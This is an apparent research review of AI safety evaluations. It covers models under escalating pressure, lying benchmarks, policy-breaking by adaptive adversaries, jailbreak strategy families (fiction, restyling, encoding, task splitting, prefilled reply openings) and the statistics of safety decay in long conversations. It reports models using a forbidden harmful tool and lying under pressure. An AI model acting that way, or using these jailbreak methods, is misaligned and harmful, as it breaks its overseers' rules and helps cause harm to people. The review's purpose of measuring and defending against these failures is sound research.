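*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would make harmful choices as pressure increased in steps. Each model worked as an agent in a simulated job, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and had a safe tool and a harmful tool for completing its task. The model's instructions described the harmful tool's consequences and forbade its use, but the safe tool always returned an error.

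Each time the model gave up or spent 12 turns without using the harmful tool, it received a message with more pressure, up to a maximum of 12 messages. The messages used six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model's own future, offers of power, and signs that nobody was checking. Each kind had five components with numbered intensities. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, while the predicted losses grew. The messages also came from increasingly senior sources, from automated notices up to executives and board members.

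On average, the 12 models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the end of the ladder.

| Model | No pressure | By the end of the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o score within about one point of each other without user pressure but far apart with it, so a test without pressure would not have shown the difference.

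Pressure explains only part of the increase. The score is cumulative, so one use of the harmful tool at any level counts as a failure for the whole scenario, and a model that keeps avoiding it may face 156 interactions instead of 12. The safe tool keeps failing throughout, which would give a model a reason to switch even without pressure. The timing suggests that the pressure messages did matter, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful tool calls came immediately after one. A run with 12 neutral reminders in their place would show how much of the effect came from the content of the messages.

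Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used pressure to study lying. They asked a model neutrally what it believed about each of about 1,500 statements of fact, repeating the question to check that the answer was stable. They then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as drafting a press release for an organisation with something to hide. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answer, but not if it was evasive.

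The ten models in MASK's main table, all now old, lied at rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. MASK doesn't grade pressure by level, so it can't show how much pressure it takes to make a model lie. It controls well for ignorance, because it doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it. When Ren and colleagues later took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had been truthful, its answers matched their classification 83.6% of the time. Models with more training compute were more accurate about facts but, if anything, less honest under pressure.

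### Pressure from a user who adapts

A real user can drop an argument that fails and try another, while a fixed script sends the same messages whatever the model replies. Tang and colleagues measured the difference this makes on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Within five turns, it accepted a false belief on 20% of the factual questions when the messages followed a fixed script, and on 50% when a model playing the user read each reply and chose from 24 tactics. With only four tactics available, the figure was 33%.

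In *SPINE*, models' positions weakened most often in response to emotional appeals, on 44.3% of the turns that used one, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 21.6% for plain contradiction and 20.0% for faulty logic. The model playing the user chose when to use each tactic, so it may have appealed to emotion when the other model's position was already weakening.

In *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (PBSuite), Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep following company rules when a user adapts to their replies. They generated 300 behavioural policies for 30 industries and put them in the system prompt. For instance, a policy might forbid a teaching assistant from editing students' essays. The paper uses "compliance" to mean obeying the policy, so its failures are what this report calls compliance with a forbidden request. Almost none of the requests would trigger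 an ordinary safety filter.

| Model | Single forbidden request | Adaptive adversary | Two to four permitted requests, then a forbidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 25.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 37.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 38.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 74.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 76.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.7% |

Pressure explains only part of the rise from under 4% to as much as 84%. The adversary could try five strategies against each rule, with up to seven turns for each, and the model failed the rule if any attempt succeeded. The single-request column instead counts individual replies. Most of the strategies also involved role-play, which disguises the request. The last column provides a useful control, since a few friendly exchanges before the forbidden request made no difference to five of the six models. The failures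 therefore came from what the adversary did with the extra turns. The judge's scores are also somewhat uncertain. On a small sample of GPT-4o's replies, the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators (0.51), who agreed more closely with each other (0.73).

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of persuasion work on which models. They trained an attacker model to choose among 40 techniques from social psychology and used it to request harmful help from four small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave way on 53% of turns that used a logical appeal, 38% that used a story, 2% that appealed to shared values and none that used flattering affirmation. Stories worked best on Qwen2.5 7B (63%), where logical appeals (47%) and cited evidence (34%) also had some success. Gemma 2 9B was vulnerable mainly to stories. Mistral 7B was vulnerable to the widest range of techniques.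 It was the only model on which appeals to a relationship or an earlier commitment contributed noticeably, though they accounted for only 7.8% of its failures.

The techniques closest to plain pressure were therefore among the least productive. Storytelling, by contrast, often changes the form of the request and is closer to a jailbreak strategy. But the attacker chose its own techniques and never tried 13 of the 40, so these figures can't show that a model is immune to any technique.

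The attacker also tended to succeed early, getting harmful help with its first message on 63 to 71% of the requests, depending on the model. Successful attacks took an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns. Feng and colleagues had rewarded the attacker for early success during training, so these figures don't describe how persuasion normally unfolds. They do show that most successes in a multi-turn test can come from a single well-chosen message rather than from persistence.

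### Does sycophancy explain it?

The usual explanation for these results is sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their replies, and both the human raters and the models trained to imitate them tend to prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. A model trained this way learns to give users what they want, and insistence is a very clear sign of what a user wants.

This explanation implies that models often give in even when they can identify the right answer, and several experiments support that. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models when they accepted the user's mistaken view, and found that it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the answer was "no" over 99% of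 the time. The effect of emotional appeals in *SPINE* is also consistent with this explanation.

However, a model that follows instructions too literally or puts too much weight on finishing its task would also give in, even when it can identify the right response. In *PropensityBench*, models most often justified using the harmful tool by saying that the task required it. The ban on admitting ignorance was in the system prompt and worked without an unhappy user in the conversation. Islam and colleagues also found that models yielded more to a user who flatly stated an answer than to one who declared her confidence in it. We would expect the opposite if models gave in mainly to please the user.

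A better test is to change how sycophantic a model is and see whether its refusals change too. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, did this with three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. They first located a pattern of internal activity that was stronger when a model flattered the user than when it answered independently. Then they trained each model on a mixture of ordinary and sycophantic replies, which made it more sycophantic. In a second version of the training, they artificially switched the pattern on. The model could then produce the sycophantic replies without learning to be as sycophantic itself, so once they switched the pattern off, it was less sycophantic than after the first version.

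In the largest model, this second version was 62.0% less sycophantic than the first, but its refusal rate on plain harmful requests was only 2.1% higher in relative terms. In the smallest model, that refusal rate fell. Boosting unrelated patterns sometimes improved refusal just as much, so the small gains can't be credited to reduced sycophancy.

The results changed when Wang, Zou and Wu added a fixed sentence urging the model to comply. Training on sycophantic replies had substantially weakened refusal under this pressure, and the second version of the training reversed about 95% of this drop in the largest model. The refusal rate under pressure was 41.1% higher with the second version than with the first, again in relative terms.

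Sycophancy thus seems to affect whether a model keeps refusing when the user insists much more than whether it refuses in the first place. That would also explain why Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 12B refused harmful requests about equally often but differed widely when a user disputed their facts. The evidence is limited, because Wang, Zou and Wu report the recovery only for selected versions of each model, used only one form of pressure, and created much of the sycophancy themselves. They also didn't measure whether the models recognised the requests as harmful, so, as they say, it is still a hypothesis that a model knows a request is harmful and helps anyway to please the user.

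## How do jailbreak strategies change what a model agrees to?

A jailbreak strategy can make a model that refuses nearly every harmful request help with most of them, yet the same strategy may have no effect on another model. A user who only applies pressure still states the request openly. A jailbreak disguises the request or changes the conditions under which the model answers it, so refusal can fail in more ways. The model may not identify what the user wants, or it may identify it but comply because other parts of its training outweigh the training to refuse.

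### Five families of strategy

Researchers have catalogued hundreds of jailbreak techniques (Wang, Yu and Zhang drew on a list of 397), but most are variations on a few ideas. They differ mainly in what the tester changes.

| Family | What the tester changes | What it tests about safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | The setting, so that the harmful content belongs to a story or a character | Whether the model looks past the story to what its reply would contain |
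| Rewording and style | The vocabulary, tone or literary form | Whether refusal depends on the meaning of a request or on familiar wording |
| Encoding | The written form, such as a cipher or a rare language | Whether refusal extends to every kind of text the model can read |
| Splitting a task | The size of each request, so that no part looks harmful | Whether the model considers what the parts add up to |
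| Control over how the reply begins | The first words of the model's own reply | Whether the model can still refuse after it has apparently agreed |

Real attacks mix these families, so a success rate for one family depends partly on how the evaluator sorted the attacks. The comic play about two booksellers, for example, is both fiction and a change of style.

Encoding and splitting requests also make the tests harder to score. A weak model that can't read a cipher and replies with nonsense passes the test, although its safety training had nothing to do with it. Sending harmless requests in the same cipher would show whether the model can read it. When a task is split across several requests, each reply may be harmless by itself, so a judge that reads the replies one by one may find no failure even when together they give the user everything she wanted.

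How much control a user has over the start of a reply depends on their access to the model as well as the wording of their prompt. People who run a model on their own hardware can write the start of its reply themselves and have the model continue from there. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can choose not to let customers do this.

### Why they work

The best-known explanation is from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt studied GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and argued that safety training fails in two ways.

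Some jailbreaks exploit what researchers have called *competing objectives*. A model learns to predict likely text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims seldom conflict in ordinary use, but a tester can write a request where following the instructions, or continuing the text naturally, leads towards an answer the model is supposed to refuse. For example, the tester can ask the model to play a role or control how its reply begins.

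The other is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. The model may learn to read ciphers and rare languages from its general training, while nearly all its examples of refusal are in ordinary prose. It can then understand requests in forms it never learnt to refuse. This explains encoding best, and probably much of the effect of unusual style.

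Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used these ideas to design new attacks, which succeeded on every request in a collection from the developers' own safety tests. They also ran a control that more directly supports the idea of competing objectives. An attack that made the model open its reply agreeably worked better than a version with a neutral opening, so telling the model how to begin doesn't fully explain the effect.

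The two failures need different remedies. More varied examples of refusal should close a gap in coverage, but they don't resolve a conflict between aims. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt doubted that larger models would solve either problem, because a larger model can also understand more kinds of disguised requests. They concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

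Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, located one weakness more exactly. A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a reply *y* to a message *x* is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

so every token depends on the ones before it. When Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training, they found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Even a model without safety training usually went on refusing if its reply began as a refusal. A safety-trained model often went on helping if its reply began as an acceptance.

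If harmful help rarely follows a refusing opening, the compliance rate is roughly

$$P(\text{help}) \approx P(\text{agreeable opening}) \times P(\text{help} \mid \text{agreeable opening})$$

Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request by agreeing 0.3% of the time, and goes on to give harmful help in 99% of those cases. It complies with about 0.3% of plain requests, which makes it look safe, but a tester who can make every reply begin with agreement gets a rate of 99%. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports almost exactly this pattern in a leading Chinese model, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under one fixed strategy of this kind.

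Retraining can make a model less likely to continue a reply that starts out harmful. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B Chat on examples in which such replies turn into refusals. When they made each model begin its reply with a short harmful opening, the original complied with about 42% of HarmBench requests and the retrained model with about 3%. The retraining helped less against attacks that used a computer search to find an effective wording.

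Their account is best understood as a detailed case of competing objectives, in which the model's tendency to continue a text consistently overrides its tendency to refuse. It explains some families of jailbreaks better than others. When a tester sends a request in cipher or in verse, the model writes the opening of its reply itself. The importance of the first words may explain why the model doesn't recover after a bad start, but not why it started badly.

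### Changing only the style

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (AHB; Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model's response to a harmful request depends on familiar wording. It takes harmful tasks from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, and rewrites them in styles from the humanities while keeping the harmful intent. Earlier work had done this with poems and tales, and AHB extends it to a wider group of styles.

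In a test of 31 frontier models, the original attacks succeeded 3.84% of the time. The rewritten ones succeeded between 36.8% and 65.0% of the time, depending on the method, and the overall attack success rate was 55.75%.

The tester's choice of style mattered, but less than departing from the usual form at all. The least effective method raised the original rate by 33 percentage points, and the most effective raised it by 28 points more than that. On the log-odds scale, which suits comparisons between rates near zero and rates near one half, these two differences are 2.7 and 1.2 units.

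Galisai and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques generalise weakly, and that a deep understanding of "non-maleficence" (the principle of doing no harm) is still missing. The weak generalisation is hard to dispute, because the models had refused nearly all of the same harmful goals when they were stated plainly. It is less clear what the models understand. Some of the rewriting conceals the goal as well as changing the style, so a model may have missed what the user was after. Asking for a poem or a tale also gives the model a competing aim, which is to write one. Asking each model separately what a rewritten request is for would help, because a model that can identify the harmful purpose and still complies has a different fault from one that can't.

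A high attack success rate doesn't mean that the replies would help a criminal as much as plain answers would, since a recipe in verse may leave out quantities.

In the analysis by Rivera and colleagues, AHB shared a factor with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so resistance to changes of style seems to be related to ordinary refusal. Models that refuse more plain requests tend to refuse more restyled ones too, even though models refuse restyled requests much less often on average.

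### Rewarding refusal without rewarding refusal of everything

A model could do well on AHB by refusing anything that resembles a poem. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, is designed to penalise such caution. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced the index on 1 December, describes it as a combination of five tests. Four are adapted from public evaluations. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and measures whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The company plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions.

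The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns: offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scores easier to interpret, because developers are unlikely to disagree much about whether a model should refuse. But it also means the scores don't measure how a jailbreak affects milder or more debatable requests.

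Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones of the same type. The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the answer rate on the harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. (The company calls the answer rate "compliance", but here it means compliance with harmless requests, so a high figure is good.) As an ordinary weighted average, the score would be

$$S = wR + (1 - w)H, \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

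where *R* is the refusal rate, *H* is the answer rate on harmless requests and *w* is the weight on refusal.

The weight on refusing harmful requests, *w*, can decide which model scores higher. For example, a strict model might refuse 99% of harmful requests but answer only 60% of harmless ones, while a more relaxed model refuses 90% and answers 95%. With *w* at 0.7, the relaxed model leads 91.5 to 87.3. With *w* at 0.9, the strict model leads 95.1 to 90.5. The order changes when *w* is about 0.8. There's no neutral value, because the right weight depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal. For weapons of mass destruction, a heavy weight on refusal seems reasonable.

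A combined score can also hide the effect of the adversarial techniques, because AA-Safety-Adversarial is only one part of it. To judge how well a model resists jailbreaks, readers need the result for that part alone, and preferably the result for the same requests without the techniques.

The index tests each model roughly as a motivated attacker would encounter it. Artificial Analysis reaches closed models through their developers' own services, where filters may add protection. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety classifiers, so their only protection is their training. This reflects the risk fairly, since an attacker can also run an open model without filters. But if a closed model does better than an open one, that doesn't show it had better safety training.

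### Can anyone rank strategies from easy to hard?

An evaluator who wants to increase difficulty step by step would like each strategy to make a request harder by a fixed amount. The formula for pressure and turns can be extended to strategies, with one more term for differences between models:

$$b_{gkm} = b_g + s_k + u_{km}$$

Here *b* with the single subscript *g* is the basic difficulty of the harmful goal, *s* is the average amount that strategy *k* adds, and *u* is how much more or less the strategy affects model *m* than it affects models in general. One ranking of strategies holds for all models only if the *u* terms are small compared with the differences in *s* between strategies.

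The differences in how models respond to each jailbreak strategy probably aren't small. If fiction produces a 40% compliance rate on one model and 10% on another, and encoding does the reverse, both strategies average 25%. They would look equally hard in a table of averages, although they aren't for either model. The AHB figures for each method are averages of this kind, over 31 models.

A model's abilities can also reverse the order. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found that some complicated attacks worked on GPT-4 but failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it lacked the skill to read the disguised request reliably. Encoding would therefore rank near the top of a difficulty scale for GPT-4 and near the bottom for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

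How much effort developers put into defenses seems to matter even more. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, the speaker reports that more capable models tend to resist jailbreaks a little better, but that the large gains, one of them about fortyfold, came from targeted investment in classifiers that flag harmful exchanges or in training specifically for robustness. Resistance also varies widely with the subject of the request, the company and the kind of access.

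*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, found large differences between companies. It tested the models under identical conditions with requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreaks, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If every jailbreak fails on a model, researchers can't tell which one is hardest for it to resist, so the ceiling effect also limits comparisons of strategies.

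The subject of the request may partly explain why some recent figures are much lower than AHB's. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Developers have good reason to concentrate their defences on these subjects. But the two benchmarks also use different models and attacks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

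A ranking of strategies can still be useful if it includes the models tested and the date. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, the networking company's study of 15 models, recommends publishing the attack success rate (ASR) for each strategy family with every model release. This would let evaluators see which families work against which models, differences that an average could hide.

### How fixed strategies lose their difficulty

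A fixed jailbreak becomes easier to resist once developers collect published examples, pair them with refusals and train the next model on them. In OpenAI's own tests, known jailbreaks had almost no success against the reasoning version of GPT-5. A template that was hard to resist one year may therefore be almost as easy to refuse as a plain request the next, even if the template is the same.

Test designers call a change in an item's difficulty *item drift*, and it distorts comparisons over time. For example, if a jailbreak item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 2, a model with an ability (θ) of 1 passes it 18% of the time. If the developer then trains the model against that jailbreak and lowers the item's difficulty for this model to 0, the pass rate rises to 82%. An evaluator who still uses the old difficulty would calculate an ability of 3 and conclude that the model had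 become much safer in general. Drift is especially risky in items that link an old scale to a new one, because it affects the estimate for every new model.

Jailbreaks become less effective over time only if the developer changes the model. The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded. In *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, FAR.AI warns that a jailbreak can therefore keep working on such a model indefinitely once someone has shared it. The same jailbreak text can also work for many different requests, so even attackers with little skill can use it on a large scale.

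The developer of a closed model can add a filter or replace the model behind the same name at any time, so an attack success rate measured in March may no longer describe the service in June. Rivera and colleagues suggest checking for such changes by comparing a service's answers to selected items with earlier answers from the model it claims to offer. They tried this method on 16 services with 500 items each.

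Evaluators can make their tests last longer by keeping them secret. Gray Swan doesn't publish its benchmark items, so that they stay out of training data, and it gets new attacks from public competitions. But outsiders can't check secret items for mistakes. New attacks also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, because both the models and the test have changed.

Testing a new model on both old and new attacks, with the same harmful goals and strategy families, would help distinguish general improvement from training against particular jailbreaks. If the model resists the old attacks but still fails on unfamiliar ones from the same family, its developer has probably trained it against particular jailbreaks. If it does better on both, the improvement is more general. AHB will need a companion set of new attacks before long, because a developer could train a model to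 refuse AHB's poems and tales without making it better at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar styles.

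## What happens as the conversation gets longer?

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply can rise even if the model is no more likely to give one on the last turn than on the first. To find out whether a model becomes more likely to give a harmful reply as the conversation goes on, a tester has to measure the risk on each turn separately.

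### Risk per turn and risk so far

Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply on 5% of turns, whatever has come before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply within *n* turns is then

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which comes to 5% after one turn, 23% after five, 40% after ten and 64% after 20. The model is exactly as safe on the twentieth turn as on the first. A tester who printed only the first and last of these figures would appear to have found a steep decline.

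The calculation assumes that turns are independent, but in real tests some requests are much riskier than others. If a model always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest, 5% of its replies are unsafe at every turn, but only 5% of its conversations contain an unsafe reply, however long they last. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, gives an upper limit for the chance of at least one unsafe reply, which is the sum of the chances at each turn. Over 20 turns at 5% each, that sum is 100%. A per-turn rate of 5% could therefore mean that anywhere from 5% to 100% of 20-turn conversations fail. A tester can narrow this range only by recording which unsafe replies came from the same conversation.

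### Time to the first unsafe reply

Several groups have applied *survival analysis* to conversations, a method medical researchers use for the similar problem of following patients until a relapse. *T* is the turn of the first unsafe reply. The *hazard* *h*(*t*) is the chance that a conversation fails at turn *t* if it hasn't failed before. The *survival curve* *S*(*t*) is the share of conversations that haven't failed by the end of turn *t*.

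$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(s)\big)$$

In the example above, the hazard stays flat at 5% while survival drops from 95% to 36%. If the model were weakening as the conversation got longer, the hazard would rise.

The "failure" can be any event the tester cares about. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the first wrong answer after a user disputes a correct one. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the first successful attack on an AI agent, and measures time in jailbreak strategies instead of turns.

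Some conversations stop before they fail, because the test reaches its limit or the attacker model won't go on. Statisticians call them *censored*. The usual way to include them is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*,

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{s \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_s}{n_s}\right)$$

where $n_s$ is the number of conversations that reach turn *s* without a failure and $d_s$ is the number that fail there. Say 100 conversations begin and 10 fail at once. Another 30 break off before the second turn, and 6 of the remaining 60 fail on it. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting 16 failures in 100 would give a survival rate of 84%, because it credits 30 conversations with passing a turn they never had. The estimate is only fair if those 30 would have gone much like the others, which is doubtful if the attacker model balked at the worst requests.

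*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the whole curve to one number, the area under it. This is the average number of steps before the event, up to the test's limit. With a constant 5% risk per turn and a limit of 20 turns, the average is 12.8.

The hazard can fall without the model growing more careful. If half the requests have a 20% risk of failure at every turn and the other half 2%, the overall hazard is 11% on the first turn and 4.5% on the tenth, because by then most of the risky requests have already failed and dropped out. *Helpful to a Fault* deals with this by comparing conditions within each harmful goal.

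### A hundred messages from a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer conversations than most multi-turn tests do. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful prompts, one asking for medical guidance that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model, with different instructions, played a user who kept pursuing the harmful goal, so neither side was more capable than the other. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

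They measure length as "depth", which counts messages from 0 at the opening request. The model's replies are at odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. A conversation to depth 101 therefore has 51 turns.

For the short conversations, both sides wrote two versions of every message, which produced a tree with 2,048 paths by depth 11. Salmani and Lewis grew ten such trees for each model and prompt. A full tree to depth 101 would be too large to generate, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and prompt.

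| Model and prompt | Safe replies at depth 1 | At depth 11 | At depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These rates are per turn and include replies given after the model had already failed in the same conversation. The extra chances to fail in a longer conversation can't explain the drop, because a model with a constant risk of failing on each turn would have the same rate in every column. Most of the drop came in the first five extra turns, when the share of safe replies fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the six rows. It fell by another 19 points over the next 45 turns.

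The starting figures are rough because each model and prompt has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees, so 85% means 17 out of 20. The replies at the bottom of a tree also share their early messages, so 2,048 of them provide much less evidence than 2,048 separate conversations would. But the drops are large, and they appear in all six rows.

Salmani and Lewis also ran the simulated user's messages through Llama Guard to check whether the replies were getting worse because the user had become more aggressive. The share of user messages classed as safe generally rose, and stayed near or above half for much of the conversation after depths 30 to 40, while the replies continued to get worse. They conclude that explicit harm in the latest message can't explain the decline, and that the earlier part of the conversation probably matters.

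This is reasonable evidence that the messages did not become more explicit, but it doesn't show much about how persuasive they were. As Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, a message that looks harmless can pursue a harmful goal indirectly. For example, once a model has started giving a set of instructions, a user may only need to ask "and then?" to get the rest.

They also state that the experiment doesn't isolate length. The number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all grow together, so they describe the result as a decline under sustained persistence. With only two prompts, the experiment can show that such a decline happens, but not how common it is. All the verdicts come from one classifier, and if earlier messages make it mark late replies more harshly, some of the measured decline comes from the classifier rather than from the model's replies.

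### Separate conversations of one to seven turns

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. They wrote 1,300 scenarios covering 13 kinds of harm, from encouraging self-harm to manipulating the user. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, played a user who tried to draw out the harmful behaviour, and ten models each played the companion. Each scenario ran as four separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of completed conversations in which the companion behaved harmfully at any point, so it measures cumulative risk rather than risk per turn.

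| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

The average failure rate nearly triples, but nine of the ten models failed less often than they would have if their single-turn risk had applied at each of the seven turns. Qwen3 32B failed in 58% of seven-turn conversations, whereas a constant risk of 23% per turn would have produced failures in 84%. MiniMax-M3 was the only exception, failing slightly more often than a constant risk would have produced (18.5% against 17.0%).

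Liao and colleagues found that in 83.6% of the seven-turn conversations that failed, the first harmful reply came after the first turn. This is a good reason to test over several turns, as they argue, but it doesn't show that the companions weakened as the conversation went on. Combining the timing of first failures with the average attack success rate (ASR) gives an approximate hazard for each stage, which is the chance that a conversation fails there if it hasn't failed already.

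| Turns | Chance of a first failure, per turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 3.0% |

The hazard rises slightly and then falls, and some of the fall must come from the weaker models and riskier scenarios dropping out. A constant hazard of 4.6% would produce failures in 28.2% of seven-turn conversations, which is almost exactly the observed figure, and 83.6% of those failures would come after the first turn. In this test, having seven chances to fail instead of one can therefore account for nearly the whole increase in failures.

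Models failed on the first turn in about 4.6% of seven-turn conversations, but in 9.8% of single-turn conversations. The simulated user may have applied more pressure when it had only one message, or the judge may have passed over the first harmful reply in a long conversation and cited a later, clearer one. Conversations of each length were run separately rather than by extending shorter ones. Models could therefore appear slightly safer in a longer test, as two did between five and seven turns.

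The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed closely with human annotators (0.95, where 1 is perfect). The users and scenarios were synthetic, and seven turns is very short for a relationship with a companion.

### How the definition of failure moves the curve

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method for models that read images as well as text, in conversations of up to ten turns. Using survival curves, the researchers estimated that the original 3-billion-parameter model would get through eight turns without a failure 6.0% of the time, and the retrained version 67.7% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, retraining raised the estimate from 12.9% to 71.2%.

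A judge model scored each reply from −3 (extremely harmful) to 3 (an ideal safe reply), and any score below 2 counted as a failure. A bare refusal scores 0, so a model that gave only bare refusals would fail on the first turn despite doing no harm. Hu and colleagues also reported the survival rate after ten turns at other thresholds.

| What counts as a failure | Original model | Retrained model |
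|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 9% | 80% |
| Bare refusals as well | 5% | 74% |
| Refusals that offer no alternative as well | 4% | 71% |
| Correct refusals that lecture the user as well | 2% | 42% |

The original model fails often under every definition, so most of its failures were harmful. The retrained model's failure rate ranges from 20% to 58% depending on the threshold. Survival curves from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both define failure the same way.

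Hu and colleagues caution that their longer conversations also contain stronger attacks, so the curves combine the effects of length and attack strength. Their results on SafeMT, an outside benchmark, show how much the choice of conversations can matter. The original 3-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 25.6% on two-turn conversations, 41.9% on four turns, 38.4% on six and 33.5% on eight. The ASR could not have fallen after four turns if these were the same conversations getting longer and it counted any failure so far.

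### Curves that rise, level off or fall

Other tests with only a few turns have found very different patterns across turns. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which a seriously ill user says she intends to treat herself and asks about medication. She then asks two follow-up questions, fixed in advance, that seek the same goal in other ways, such as by asking what doctors usually prescribe. Eight models received the same messages.

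*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) also used medical questions but added pressure from the second turn on. In one version the follow-ups were fixed, and in another GPT-4o mini acted as the attacker and chose its tactics after reading each reply. The figures below are the share of unsafe replies on each turn.

| Test | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-treatment, eight models, fixed follow-ups | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | – |
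| GPT-4.1 mini, fixed pressure | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, adaptive attacker | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adaptive attacker | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

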